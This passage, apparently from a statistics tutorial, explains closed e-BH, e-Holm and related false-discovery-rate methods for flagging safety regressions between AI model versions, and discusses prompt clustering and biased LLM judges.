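When the average e-value is at least 1, no rule that treats the probes alike can safely merge the e-values into a larger number. Suppose a rule merged e-values of 40 and 22 into a number above their average of 31. Two true nulls could have e-values of 40 and 22 with probability 1/62, 22 and 40 with probability 1/62, and both zero otherwise. Each e-value has an expected value of (40 + 22)/62 = 1, so both are valid. But the merged number exceeds 31 with probability 2/62, so its expected value exceeds 1. An evaluator who knows nothing about how the e-values depend on each other can't exclude this case.

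Each e-value in the averages must be valid on its own. Earlier, the evaluator multiplied her e-values by weights of 1.5, 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 before running e-BH. The results are only compound e-values. She can't average them in this way because, if flattery were the only true null, its weighted e-value could have an expected value of 1.5. Dividing each sum by m instead of |S| would restore validity, but Xu and colleagues show that the method then gives the same list as e-BH.

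### The five-probe example solved

The e-values were 40 for flattery (probe 1), 22 for false claims of success (2), 12 for leaking private data (3), 1 for helping with fraud (4) and 0.5 for insulting the user (5). To check the list {1, 2, 3} at level 0.1, the evaluator only needs the subset with the lowest average e-value for each possible number of false flags, rather than all 31 non-empty subsets.

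| False flags if S is the set of true nulls | Subset S with the lowest average | Average e-value | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | {3, 4, 5} | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| 2 of 3 | {2, 3, 4, 5} | 8.9 | 6.7 |
| 3 of 3 | {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} | 15.1 | 10 |

Every average is high enough, so closed e-BH flags all three. The lists {1} and {1, 2} are also allowed.

The subset {3, 4, 5} rules out the other lists that include leaks. Its average of 4.5 is high enough for a list of three, where a false flag for leaks would make up a third of the list. A list of two needs an average of 5, so {1, 3} and {2, 3} fail, and leaks alone would need 10. The evaluator can therefore report leaks only alongside both of the stronger findings. The list {2} also fails, because {2, 4, 5} averages 7.8 and a list of one needs 10.

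Helping with fraud can't join any list. The subset {4} has an e-value of 1, but it would need at least 2.5 for fraud to join a list of four, or 2 for a list of five. No other method that controls the false discovery rate for all valid e-values could flag fraud either. Suppose that fraud is the only true null and that every evaluation gives these same e-values. Fraud's e-value would then always be 1, which is still valid. If a method put fraud on a list of four, a quarter of the list would be false every time, and on a list of five a fifth would be, both above the limit of a tenth.

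### Why closed e-BH never flags fewer probes than e-BH

Suppose e-BH produces the list L. Every e-value on it is at least m/(α|L|), so the e-values in a subset S add up to at least |L ∩ S| times that amount. Dividing by |S|, which is at most m, gives

$$E_S\;\ge\;\frac{|L\cap S|}{|S|}\cdot\frac{m}{\alpha|L|}\;\ge\;\frac{|L\cap S|}{\alpha|L|}.$$

The e-BH list is therefore always allowed. Closed e-BH flags the k probes with the largest e-values, using the largest k for which those probes form an allowed list, so it flags every probe that e-BH flags.

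These inequalities also show where e-BH wastes evidence. It treats every subset as if it had m members, and it ignores both the amount by which a flagged e-value exceeds the threshold and the e-values of unflagged probes. Closed e-BH uses all of this information, so, oddly, raising one probe's e-value can cause a different probe to be flagged. Suppose there are only two probes, with e-values of 18 and 0. At level 0.1, closed e-BH flags neither, because their average of 9 is below the required 10. If the second e-value rises to 2, the average reaches 10 and closed e-BH flags the first probe but not the second.

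Another oddity is that ties can leave the evaluator with two equally long lists and no statistical reason to prefer one. With e-values of 20, 5 and 5, for example, a list can include the first probe and either of the others, but not all three.

Closed e-BH can also flag a probe whose e-value is below 1/α, the threshold for a single test. Xu, Fischer and Ramdas (2025), in *Bringing closure to FDR control*, attribute this to the subsets with one member, which require each flagged e-value to be at least 1/(α|L|). Larger subsets add requirements on average e-values. In the five-probe example, if the e-value for fraud had been 4.5 instead of 1, closed e-BH would have flagged it in a list of four, although the e-BH threshold for the fourth probe is 12.5.

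In an extreme case, with five e-values of 18, 14, 10, 6 and 2, e-BH flags nothing and closed e-BH flags everything. The five average exactly 10, which is enough evidence that they are not all null. If only the weakest is null, one flag in five is false, and an e-value of 2 is just enough to meet the requirement for that case. The limit on the FDR applies to the whole list, but an e-value of 2 is weak evidence that one particular behaviour got worse, so the evaluator would do well to publish the e-values next to the flags.

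The gain from closed e-BH depends on how many probes it flags. Suppose there are 200 probes, the level is 0.1, and every unflagged probe has an e-value of zero, which is the worst case. The table shows the smallest e-value a flagged probe can have, provided the other flagged probes have e-values that keep the averages high enough.

| Flags out of 200 | Weakest flag, e-BH | Weakest flag, closed e-BH |
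|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 191 |
| 50 | 40 | 30.2 |
| 100 | 20 | 10.1 |
| 150 | 13.3 | 3.4 |

The second column is m/(α|L|). The third is (m − |L| + 1)/(α|L|), which comes from the subset containing the weakest flag and all the unflagged probes. In the worst case, where the unflagged probes all have e-values of zero, closed e-BH lowers the threshold by less than 5% if a new model is worse on ten behaviours out of 200. It lowers the threshold far more if a change damaged half of them. Unflagged probes usually have e-values above zero, which lowers the threshold further.

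### The same idea for p-values

BY is equivalent to sorting the p-values into m equal bins, converting them into e-values and applying e-BH. Closed BY sorts and converts them separately for every subset S, using the size of S instead of m. The bins then cover the range from 0 to α/h, where h is the harmonic number for the size of S, so smaller subsets have a wider range. For two probes, the range at level 0.1 extends to 0.067, while for 200 it stops at 0.017. The e-value of S is

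$$E_S=\frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_{i\in S}\frac{1}{b_i},$$

where b_i is the number of the bin that contains the i-th p-value. P-values beyond the last bin add nothing.

Xu and colleagues prove that closed BY limits the FDR under any dependence and never flags fewer probes than BY. Suppose five probes have p-values of 0.010, 0.020, 0.030, 0.040 and 0.045. At level 0.1, each is slightly above its BY threshold, so BY flags none, while closed BY flags all five. Holm's method would also flag all five, and it limits the FWER as well, so in this example closed BY improves on BY but not on Holm's method. Unlike closed e-BH, closed BY never flags a probe that would fail a single test at level α, because a p-value above α gives the subset containing only that probe an e-value of zero.

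Two methods are called closed BY. Xu and colleagues (2025) used the name for closed e-BH applied to p-values converted as in BY, with m bins for every subset. Either version can flag more than the other, depending on the data, but the newer one did better on the real datasets in the 2026 paper.

Xu and colleagues improve Su's correction in a similar way. With one p-value of 0.004 and four of 0.025, Su's correction at level 0.1 flags only the first, while the closed version flags all five. Both versions assume that the true nulls are positively dependent on one another.

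BH was harder to improve. The most obvious e-collection for BH only gives back the BH list, and Goeman needed a more complicated one for closed BH. Ramdas has since found a simpler route, which he calls anchoring. Let B be the list that BH produces. He starts from the self-referential value of each subset and adds a second term:

$$E_S=\frac{|B\cap S|}{\alpha|B|}+\Big(1-\frac{|S|}{m}\Big)F_S,$$

where F_S is any valid e-value for the subset. Under PRDS, the first term has an expected value of at most |S|/m if all the nulls in S are true. For a subset with half the probes, it uses at most half of the permitted expected value of 1, and the second term uses the rest. The BH list stays allowed because every E_S is at least as large as before.

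F_S can come from a second run of BH on the same data at twice the level. In one of Ramdas's simulations, with 100 independent tests at level 0.05, this raised power from 89.5% to 94.9% when 90 of the effects were real, but didn't raise it when 10 or 50 were real. It can't flag anything if BH flags nothing. Ramdas also gives anchored versions of e-BH and BY, which improve on the originals. Depending on the results, they can flag more or fewer probes than the closed versions.

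### Computation and software

With 200 probes there are about 10⁶⁰ subsets, too many to check one by one, so closed e-BH checks only the subsets most likely to fail. Suppose that a of the k probes on a list are false flags. The evidence against this is weakest when the false flags are the a probes with the smallest e-values on the list. The subset's average e-value must reach a/(αk), so the subset most likely to fail also includes every unflagged probe with an e-value below a/(αk). Closed e-BH therefore checks only one subset for each combination of k and a.

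In 2025, Xu and colleagues published an algorithm that took on the order of m³ steps for m probes. The 2026 version takes on the order of m² log m steps, because a quick search through the sorted e-values finds which unflagged probes to include. For 200 probes, that is a few hundred thousand steps, which a laptop completes almost instantly. Closed BY still takes about m³ steps.

The R package eClosure and the Python package eclosure implement both methods and the improved version of Su's correction. The evaluator supplies an FDR level and one e-value or p-value per probe. The software cannot check whether the e-values or p-values are valid.

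### Can closed e-BH itself be improved?

Statisticians call a method admissible if no other method with the same error limit always keeps every flag the first one raises and sometimes adds more. e-BH is not admissible, since closed e-BH improves on it. Sun and Wang studied whether any method improves on closed e-BH in the same way. They considered versions that use a weighted average of the e-values in each subset, with weights that add up to 1. Some versions also include the constant 1 in the average.

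Sun and Wang proved that every version without the constant is admissible at every level, if the comparison covers all the lists a method allows. The proof extends the argument about fraud in the five-probe example. If another method allowed one more list for some set of e-values, the evidence against some subset S would be too weak for that list. Sun and Wang then construct a case in which S is the true set of nulls, those e-values occur with a small probability, and the other method's FDR is above α.

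The result is slightly weaker if each method must report a single list. Closed e-BH with plain averages is then admissible only when α is below one half. To see why, suppose there are two probes and α is 0.5. The evaluator could flag both whenever their average e-value is at least 2. If both nulls are true, the average limits the FDR as usual. If only one is true, exactly half of the list is false, which is within the limit. This rule sometimes flags both probes when closed e-BH would flag only one. Evaluators are unlikely to accept a list that is half false, so the condition hardly matters in practice. Weighted versions are also admissible below one half if every weight is positive.

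Weights let the evaluator use what she suspected before the evaluation, but she has to fix them without looking at the e-values. Suppose she had expected leaks to get worse and gave them a weight of 0.6 in the subset {3, 4, 5}, with 0.2 each for fraud and insults. The e-value of that subset would be 7.5 instead of 4.5. If she had given the 0.6 to insults instead, the subset's e-value would be 2.9, below the 3.3 needed for a list of three, and leaks would drop off the list.

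An admissible method can still miss something that e-BH flags. Suppose one of the five probes has an e-value of 50 and the rest have zero. e-BH flags that probe, but a weighted version that gives it a weight of 0.1 in the full set does not, because the weighted e-value for that set is only 5. Sun and Wang show that, without the constant, a weighted version can flag everything e-BH flags only if it gives every probe in every subset a weight of at least 1/m, where m is the total number of probes. The weights in the full set must therefore all be equal.

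An evaluator with no prior suspicions will want a method that treats all probes alike. When α is below 1/m, plain averaging is the best of these methods, meaning it allows every list that any of the others allows. At α = 0.1, this covers evaluations with up to nine probes. With ten or more, no single method is best, because mixing in the constant helps in some cases and hurts in others.

Suppose that 199 of 200 probes show overwhelming evidence and the last has an e-value of zero. Closed e-BH does not flag the last probe. A method that assigns a constant e-value of 1 to every subset containing a single probe flags all 200, since at most one flag in 200 would be false. But this method can never report fewer than ten probes, because a shorter list would require each of those subsets to have an e-value above 1.

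These results apply to methods that assume nothing about the e-values beyond their validity. They do not extend to p-values, and Sun and Wang show that the newer closed BY procedure is not admissible. For example, if five probes are tested at level 0.1, with four p-values below 0.0087 and the fifth at 0.15, closed BY flags four, but an improved version can flag all five with the same limit on the FDR.

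### Comparing several variants of a model

So far, any subset of probes could be the true set of nulls. This makes sense for 200 different behaviours, because a model can get worse at one of them without changing on the others. But comparisons between several models are logically linked, which can rule out many subsets.

Suppose a developer has four variants of a model, A, B, C and D, and wants to know which differ on one probe. There are six pairs, and the null hypothesis for each pair is that the two variants have the same long-run failure rate. If A and B have the same rate, and B and C have the same rate, then A and C must too. So only 15 of the 64 subsets of the six nulls can be the set of true nulls.

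| Which variants are equal | True nulls | Number of patterns |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 6 | 1 |
| Three of them | 3 | 4 |
| Two separate pairs | 2 | 3 |
| One pair | 1 | 6 |
| None | 0 | 1 |

The e-closure condition only has to hold for subsets that could be the true set of nulls, so the developer can ignore the other 49 subsets. Xu and colleagues give an example with an e-value of 4/α for A against B (40 at level 0.1), 1/α each for A against C and A against D (10 each), and zero for the other three pairs. e-BH flags nothing. Closed e-BH without the logical links between the pairs flags only the difference between A and B.

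It can't flag all three of A's differences because of the subset that combines A against C with the three zeros. The average there is 2.5, and a list of three needs 3.3. But this subset can't be the true set of nulls. If B, C and D are equal to one another and A equals C, then A also equals B and D. Once the developer drops the impossible subsets, the remaining ones all have enough evidence:

- If all four variants are equal, the average is 10 and the list needs 10.
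- If A, C and D are equal, the average is 6.7 and the list needs 6.7.
- If A equals C and B equals D, the average is 5 and the list needs 3.3.

The other possible patterns have at least as much to spare as one of these. One flag becomes three, with no new data.

Comparing more models rules out an even greater share of the subsets. Mandujano Reyes compared six models in 15 pairs, and only 203 of the 32,768 subsets of those pairs are possible. The fast algorithm for closed e-BH ignores these links, but a computer can easily check 203 subsets directly. Shaffer's refinement of Holm's method uses the same links to limit the FWER.

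The links between the hypotheses are weaker when the developer asks which variants are worse instead of which differ. Suppose A, B, C and D are successive versions, and each null hypothesis is that the later version of a pair is no worse than the earlier one. Any ranking of the four versions is then possible, so there are 24 patterns instead of 15. With the same six e-values as before, the developer can again flag only one pair. For example, the failure rates could be 20% for A, 30% for B, 25% for C and 18% for D. Then D is no worse than any earlier version and C is no worse than B, so these four nulls are true. Their average e-value is 2.5, which is too low to allow a list of three flagged pairs.

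A margin weakens the links further. With a margin of two percentage points, B can be within the margin of A, and C within the margin of B, while C is three points worse than A. The number of possible patterns rises to 36. If the developer compares B, C and D only with A, every combination of true and false nulls is possible, so the links don't help her.

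## Can the list of flags be shortened after seeing the results?

An evaluator with forty flags may want to put only the five most alarming in her summary. If the forty came from a method that limits the FDR to 0.1, that limit applies to the complete list and not to the five, most of which could be false.

Suppose 36 of her 200 behaviours are truly worse, each by a small amount but with overwhelming evidence from a large probe. Four of the other 164 have e-values of 50 by chance. They come from small probes, where an unlucky sample can produce an apparent increase of 20 percentage points. The e-BH threshold for a list of 40 is 50, so e-BH flags all 40, and the FDP is 4/40 = 0.1. If she then reports only the five largest apparent increases, four of the five are false.

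The 36 true flags made it easier for false ones to get onto the list, because they lowered the e-BH threshold to 50. For a list of five, the threshold is 400. The true flags also kept the share of false flags small, until she dropped most of the true ones.

The FDR limit doesn't make this outcome rare. An unchanged behaviour can have an e-value of 50 with probability 1/50, so 164 of them can produce 3.28 such values per evaluation on average. If these values always occur four at a time and every other unchanged behaviour has an e-value of zero, four false flags appear in 82% of evaluations. The FDR is then 0.82 × 0.1 = 0.082 for the full list, but 0.82 × 0.8 = 0.66 for the five largest increases. Choosing five flags at random would have kept the FDR at 0.082, because a random sample has the same expected share of false flags as the whole list.

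Helmut Finner and Markus Roters described this problem in 2001 and called it "cheat with FDR". Xu and colleagues repeat the phrase and note that researchers can do it without meaning to. Biologists often use a chart called a volcano plot to discard findings with small estimated effects. Ebrahimpoor and Goeman warn in *Inflated false discovery rate due to volcano plots* (2021) that this can push the FDR above its limit. Keeping only the smallest p-values on a BH list is also unsafe if the researcher decides how many to keep after seeing them.

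*Tree-based differential testing using inferential uncertainty for RNA-seq* compared methods for detecting changes in gene activity. Among the findings that one method made and another did not, the FDR was often above the target. An AI evaluator would run the same risk if she applied both BH and e-BH and studied only the flags that BH added.

Still, researchers can have good reasons to choose among their findings. *Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research* (2012) describes a researcher who notices a common theme in the second, third and fourth findings and wants to follow up those instead of the first. An evaluator might likewise care most about three flags that all involve deceiving the user.

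### Which shorter lists keep the guarantee

The e-closure principle produces a collection of allowed lists, and its guarantee covers the worst of them:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{L\ \text{allowed}}\mathrm{FDP}(L)\Big]\le\alpha.$$

Statisticians call this simultaneous FDR control. The FDR would be at most α even if someone knew which flags were false and always picked the allowed list with the largest share of them. The evaluator can therefore choose among the allowed lists for any reason, including how alarming the behaviours are. *The e-Partitioning Principle of False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) recommends checking that a shortened list is allowed, because only allowed lists keep the guarantee.

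The five alarming flags fail the check on the subset of all 164 unchanged behaviours, whose e-values add up to 200 and average 1.2. If these are the true nulls, a tenth of the full list is false, which requires an average of at least 1. But four fifths of the shorter list is false, which requires an average of at least 8.

In the earlier example with five probes, closed e-BH flagged flattery, false claims of success and leaks of private data. The evaluator may shorten this list to the first two or to flattery alone, but she may not report only flattery and leaks.

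Suppose, for example, that leaks, fraud and insults are the true nulls. In two evaluations out of nine, their e-values are 12, 1 and 0.5 in random order, and otherwise all three are zero. The three nonzero values average 4.5, so each e-value is valid, with an expected value of 2/9 × 4.5 = 1. If the evaluator reported only flattery and whichever null had the 12, half of her list would be false discoveries in two evaluations out of nine, for an FDR of 0.11. If she also reported false claims of success, the FDR would be 0.074.

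How much she can shorten a list depends on how far the evidence exceeds the minimum. Suppose ten of 200 probes have equal e-values and the rest have e-values of zero. At level 0.1, closed e-BH allows the following choices.

| E-value of each of the ten | Lists she may report |
|---|---|
| 200 | all ten only |
| 390 | any five or more |
| 960 | any two or more |
| 1,910 | any of the ten, alone or together |

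The evaluator can also use the fast algorithm from Xu and colleagues to check any list she proposes, even one that skips some of the largest e-values. If she groups her flags under headings such as deception and privacy, she can check each group separately. The FDR limit for the complete list doesn't automatically apply to each group.

Closed BY and the closed version of Su's correction offer similar choices, and the evaluator can always report the original method's list with either one. Closed BH is much less flexible. Goeman warns that an evaluator who uses it may not switch to the ordinary BH list after seeing the results, so they have to choose between BH and closed BH in advance.

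Another option is to use closed testing. Goeman and colleagues explain that it gives bounds on the number of false flags that hold for every possible list at once. The evaluator can then pick any flags she likes, but the bound for her choice may be too weak to be useful.

### An inner list and an outer list

An FDR limit means something different for a very short list. If the list has one flag, its FDP is either 0 or 1, so the FDR of a method that always reports one flag is the probability that the flag is false.

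This also lets the evaluator form a stricter inner list from the same e-values, containing every probe that closed e-BH allows as a list of one. If the inner list contains a false flag, that flag alone is an allowed list with an FDP of 1, so the largest FDP among the allowed lists is 1. The expected value of that maximum is at most α, so the probability of a false flag on the inner list is also at most α. The inner list therefore controls the FWER at α, as Xu and colleagues prove for any method with simultaneous FDR control.

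In the five-probe example, the inner list contains only flattery, while the outer list also has leaks and false claims of success. The evaluator can publish both. Someone deciding whether to delay a release could act on the inner list, and a team looking for problems to investigate could start from the outer one. The evaluator may also drop entries from the inner list for any reason, because removing flags can't add a false one.

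The same argument limits how much freedom any FDR method can offer. If an evaluator may shorten her list in any way, she may keep any single flag alone, so the whole list must meet the stricter FWER limit.

### e-Holm

The inner list from closed e-BH is the same as the list from e-Holm, Vovk and Wang's name for closed testing with average e-values when the aim is to limit the FWER. Hartog and Lei (2025), in *Family-wise Error Rate Control with E-values*, show that this amounts to comparing each e-value with a single threshold:

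$$E_i \ge \frac{1}{\alpha}+\sum_{j=1}^{m}\max\Big\{\frac{1}{\alpha}-E_j,\;0\Big\}.$$

The sum is the total amount by which e-values below 1/α fall short of it. A flagged probe needs enough evidence to make up this total, because the hardest subset for it to pass contains every probe below 1/α. In the five-probe example, 1/α is 10, and fraud falls short by 9 and insults by 9.5. The threshold is therefore 10 + 9 + 9.5 = 28.5, so flattery passes with an e-value of 40 and false claims of success miss with 22.

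e-Holm never flags fewer probes than the ordinary Holm method applied to 1/E. On the five probes, the ordinary method would need an e-value of at least 50 to flag anything. The advantage grows when many behaviours are worse. With 200 probes at level 0.1, Holm's method needs the largest e-value to reach 2,000 before it can flag any probe. If 100 probes have e-values above 10 and the other 100 have zero, the e-Holm threshold is 1,010. If only ten are above 10, it is 1,910, so the improvement is small.

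### Switching between the two lists

The evaluator might prefer to publish one list and choose the error rate based on its length. Xu and colleagues suggest fixing a minimum length r in advance. If closed e-BH flags at least r probes, she reports that list, and otherwise she reports the e-Holm list. With r = 10 and α = 0.1, she would use the FDR only when one false flag would make up at most a tenth of the list. In the five-probe example, she would report only flattery.

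If she reports the longer list, the loss is the FDP. If she reports the e-Holm list, the loss is 1 when the list contains any false flag and 0 otherwise. Both losses are at most α times the average e-value of the true nulls, so the expected loss of the whole rule is at most α. The rule also keeps the ordinary FDR at or below α, because the FDP is never larger than this loss.

The guarantee averages over both outcomes and doesn't apply to each separately. Suppose she reports a short list in one out of every ten evaluations. Every short list could contain a false flag without violating a limit of 0.1, provided the long lists in the other nine contained none.

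Both lists must come from the same averages. If she used Holm's method on ordinary p-values for the short list and closed e-BH for the long one, each would be valid alone, but choosing between them after seeing the results could give an error rate of up to 2α.

### Choosing the level afterwards

The evaluator might also want to change α, tightening it if the evidence is strong or relaxing it if she finds nothing. Xu and colleagues prove that she can do this if none of the e-values for the subsets depends on α. Closed e-BH meets this condition if she sets her bets without using α. Closed BY doesn't meet it by default, because it uses α to convert p-values into e-values, but she can fix one level for the conversion in advance and then choose the reporting level freely. Boosted e-values have the same problem, since the boosting factor depends on thresholds set by α.

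At any level α, every allowed list satisfies FDP/α ≤ E_N, where E_N is the average e-value of the true nulls. The right-hand side doesn't depend on α, so the inequality still holds if she chooses the level from the data. Writing α̂ for the chosen level, we get

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\mathrm{FDP}}{\hat\alpha}\right]\le 1.$$

For the five-probe example, the table gives the lowest level at which closed e-BH allows each list, rounded up.

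| List | Lowest level |
|---|---|
| Flattery | 0.075 |
| Flattery and false claims of success | 0.067 |
| The same two and leaks | 0.076 |
| The same three and fraud | 0.34 |
| All five | 0.54 |

She could report the list of three at level 0.076 instead of 0.1. She could also add fraud, but she would report the longer list at level 0.34, so readers would see how weak the evidence for it is.

Fischer and Sechidis (2025), in *Choosing the nominal level post-hoc with knockoffs using e-values*, tested this kind of flexibility on knockoffs, a method that selects relevant variables by comparing each one with an artificial copy. At level 0.2, the ordinary method must select either at least five variables or none. It selected none in 1,490 of 2,000 simulated datasets, each with only three relevant variables. In those 1,490 datasets, the flexible version selected an average of 3.27 variables at an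 average level of 0.313. In the other 510, the two methods selected the same variables, but the flexible version did so at an average level of 0.178. The average false discovery proportion (FDP) over all the datasets stayed below 0.2 for both methods.

Running BH at several levels and reporting the best result does not give the same guarantee. Suppose all the nulls are true and the p-values are independent, so BH produces a false list with probability exactly α. The evaluator reports level 0.01 if BH flags anything there, and otherwise tries 0.1. She reports a false list at level 0.01 with probability 0.01, and at level 0.1 with probability 0.09. The expected ratio of the false discovery proportion to the reported level is 0.01/0.01 + 0.09/0.1 = 1.9, nearly twice the limit of 1. Trying 0.001 first would raise it to 2.8. Hartog and Lei show that Holm's method has the same flaw, whereas e-Holm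 keeps the corresponding ratio for the FWER at or below 1.

Even with valid e-values, a list reported at level 0.01 is not necessarily more reliable than one reported at 0.1. Suppose the evaluator chooses level 0.01 in one evaluation out of a hundred, and every flag on those lists is false. In the other 99, she uses level 0.1 and makes no false flags. The expected ratio is 0.01 × 1/0.01 = 1, so the guarantee holds. But a reader who trusted only the lists with the strictest level would see only false flags. The guarantee allows this because it bounds the ratio averaged over all evaluations, rather than the error rate conditional on the chosen level.

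The evaluator can keep the ordinary FDR limit by setting a maximum level in advance. If she never goes above 0.1, the FDP is at most 0.1 times the ratio, so the FDR is at most 0.1. She can still lower the level when the evidence allows it. If she is willing to go up to 0.34 to include fraud, then by the same argument the FDR is only guaranteed to be at most 0.34, even if she usually reports a lower level.

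## What can make the e-values themselves wrong?

The e-BH guarantee holds under any dependence between probes, but each true null's e-value must have an expected value of at most 1. The bets described earlier meet this condition if the prompts within a probe are independent and the judge treats both models alike. If either assumption fails, the expected value may exceed 1, and neither e-BH nor closed e-BH corrects for that.

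### Prompts that share an outcome

Suppose a probe has 100 prompts, ten paraphrases of each of ten templates. For simplicity, suppose also that the two models differ on every prompt and that all ten paraphrases of a template have the same outcome. The new model is no worse than the baseline overall, so it does worse on each template with probability one half.

An evaluator who treats the 100 prompts as independent multiplies her money by 1.4 or 0.6 for each one. A template that goes against the new model then multiplies it by 1.4¹⁰ ≈ 28.9, and one that goes against the baseline by 0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006. Over ten independent templates, the expected value is

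$$\left(\frac{1.4^{10}+0.6^{10}}{2}\right)^{10}\approx 4\times 10^{11},$$

when it should be at most 1.

Most of this total comes from the rare case in which all ten templates go against the new model, but less extreme cases also cause false flags. At least seven templates go against it 17% of the time, and the supposed e-value is then at least 3,700. In a 200-probe evaluation, that is enough for e-BH to flag the probe at level 0.1 even if no other probe qualifies. If all 190 unchanged behaviours in that evaluation had probes like this, the evaluator could expect about 33 false flags.

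The repair is to place one bet per template. The evaluator takes D, the new model's result minus the baseline's on each prompt, averages it over a template's paraphrases and multiplies her money by

$$1+\lambda(\bar D-\delta).$$

A template's average over its paraphrases also lies between −1 and 1. Its expected value is at most δ under the null however the paraphrases are related, so only the templates need to be independent. With seven templates against the new model and three against the baseline, the e-value is now 1.4⁷ × 0.6³ ≈ 2.3 instead of 3,700. If a template's paraphrases disagree, with six against the new model, two against the baseline and two ties, its average is 0.4 and its factor is 1.16.

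Ten templates can provide only limited evidence, however many paraphrases each has. Even at the largest possible stake, each template can at most double the e-value, so the maximum is 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Lee and Ren (2026), in *Selection from Hierarchical Data with Conformal e-values*, similarly found that when selecting promising candidates from grouped data, the power of their e-values depended mostly on the number of groups. Drawing one observation at random from each group was usually more powerful but less stable than weighting observations by group size. For the bets used here, averaging over each template's paraphrases is better than drawing one at random, because at any fixed stake the logarithm of the e-value grows at least as fast on average.

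Real paraphrases seldom agree perfectly, but partial agreement also matters. Mandujano Reyes simulated clusters of 8 to 24 related questions and found that the standard error of a model's average score was about 1.4 to 2.1 times what a calculation ignoring the clusters would give. At 2.1 times, the questions carry less information than a quarter as many independent questions would. Comparing two models on the same questions can cancel some of this effect, but the evaluator can't rely on that, so she should place one bet for each group of prompts that share a template, source document or conversation. In Anthropic's audit, which had about twice as many sessions as scenario descriptions, the natural choice would be one bet per scenario.

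### These prompts or prompts like them

Repeated runs of one prompt are related in the same way, so the earlier advice to average them into one score also applies to them. Whether the evaluator has to average them depends on what she wants to claim.

Suppose each model is worse on half of all the prompts she could have written, so neither is worse overall. By chance, the new model is worse on seven of the ten prompts in her probe. If she runs each prompt a thousand times, she can show almost beyond doubt that the new model is worse on these ten prompts taken together. But she has learned little about other prompts, because she has still tried only ten, and they split seven to three.

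A claim about fixed prompts suits a standard benchmark or a set of past failures that a developer wants to keep from recurring. If each model always gives the same answer to a given prompt, one run is enough to compare the models on those prompts, without any statistics. Most safety evaluators want a claim about a population of prompts, as in the examples so far, so they need prompts drawn independently from that population. In practice, the population is the prompts that their writing method would produce. If one language model wrote all 300 prompts from one instruction, the claim covers other prompts it would write from that instruction, which may differ a lot from what users ask.

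If the claim is about fixed prompts, bets with a constant stake remain valid even though the gap between the models varies from prompt to prompt. Let dᵢ be the long-run gap on prompt i, and let the average gap be at most δ. The models' answers to different prompts are independent, so the expected value of the bets is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1+\lambda(d_i-\delta)\big)\;\le\;\big(1+\lambda(\bar d-\delta)\big)^n\;\le\;1.$$

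The first step holds because non-negative numbers with a given average have the largest product when they are all equal. A mixture of constant stakes is also valid, but a stake that changes along the way may not be. If the new model does worse on the first 50 prompts and the baseline does worse on the last 50, a stake based on the latest results would raise the e-value over the first half and fall to zero soon after the second half began.

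The way testers find prompts can also create a false difference. Suppose both models fail on 5% of prompts, but on different ones. If red-teamers search until they have 50 prompts that break the new model and then try the same prompts on the baseline, the new model will look far worse. Running both models again on those 50 prompts doesn't help, because the search selected prompts that the new model fails on.

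### When the judge treats the models differently

A judge makes two kinds of mistake. It can miss misbehaviour, and it can mark acceptable answers as bad. If a model's true rate of misbehaviour is θ, the judge catches a share s of the bad answers, and it wrongly marks a share f of the acceptable ones, the measured rate is on average

$$s\theta+f(1-\theta).$$

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use an equivalent formula to correct scores from judge models.

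Suppose both models misbehave in 5% of their answers and the judge catches every case. The judge also wrongly flags 3% of the new model's acceptable answers, but only 1% of the baseline's. The measured rates are then 7.85% for the new model and 5.95% for the baseline.

With a margin of zero, enough data makes a false flag almost certain. If the two models misbehave on the same prompts, all the discordant pairs come from the judge's mistakes. In that case, about 2.8% of prompts count only against the new model and 0.9% only against the baseline. With the best fixed bet, the supposed e-value typically reaches 2,000 after about 1,500 prompts and then doubles about every 140 prompts.

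A margin of two percentage points would just cover this judge's bias of 1.9 points. But if the new model's true rate had risen by one point, which is within the margin, the measured gap would be nearly three points and the evaluator could still raise a false flag. If she has good reason to think the bias is below two points, she can add two points to her margin, though she would then miss smaller regressions.

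Mistakes that affect both models equally are less harmful. If the judge flags 80% of bad answers and wrongly flags 3% of acceptable ones as bad, regardless of model and prompt, the measured gap is 0.8 − 0.03 = 0.77 times the true gap. This shrinkage reduces the evaluator's statistical power, but it can't move a gap from inside the margin to outside it.

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) points out that a judge can have different error rates for two versions of an agent even if it treats them identically on every task. For example, suppose failures on half the prompts in a probe are obvious and the judge always catches them, while failures on the other half are subtle and it catches only half of them. The new model fails on 10% of the first kind of prompt and never on the second, while the baseline does the reverse. Both fail on 5% of all prompts, but the measured rates are 5% for the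 new model and 2.5% for the baseline.

### Evidence of judge bias

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested judges on requirements that a program could check, such as whether code works. When an answer failed a requirement, judges could be more than 50% more likely to wrongly pass it if it was their own. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, this self-preference skewed scores by up to 10 points. Using several judges reduced the bias but didn't remove it. A developer who uses a new model to judge both itself and its predecessor may therefore miss regressions, while using the predecessor as the judge may produce false flags. The judges also favoured models from their own family, which could offset some of the bias when both versions are from the same family as the judge.

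Style also affects judges' verdicts. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (*Safer or Luckier?*, 2025) had 11 judges compare answers with copies that were identical except for an added apology at the start. GPT-4 Turbo almost always rated the apologetic copy as safer, while Command R tended to pick the original. When the answers came from two different models, adding apologies to one side shifted the results by at most about 15 percentage points. These judges are now old, and they compared answers side by side instead of scoring them separately.

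*Know Thy Judge* (2025) reports a similar effect for safety judges that score single answers. When another model rewrote the answers as stories, three of the judges missed more of the harmful ones, with miss rates rising by 24, 20 and 12 percentage points, while human judgements hardly changed. Such judges could miss a real regression in a new model that has a more literary style.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used 6,642 human labels to check judges on answers to adversarial prompts. The judges' accuracy varied with the model under test and the type of attack, and was often close to chance. The human labellers saw only answers that one automatic judge had already marked as harmful, so the results don't show how often judges are wrong overall. However, in *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, comparisons between models were stable across judges, relative to the variation between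 repeated runs.

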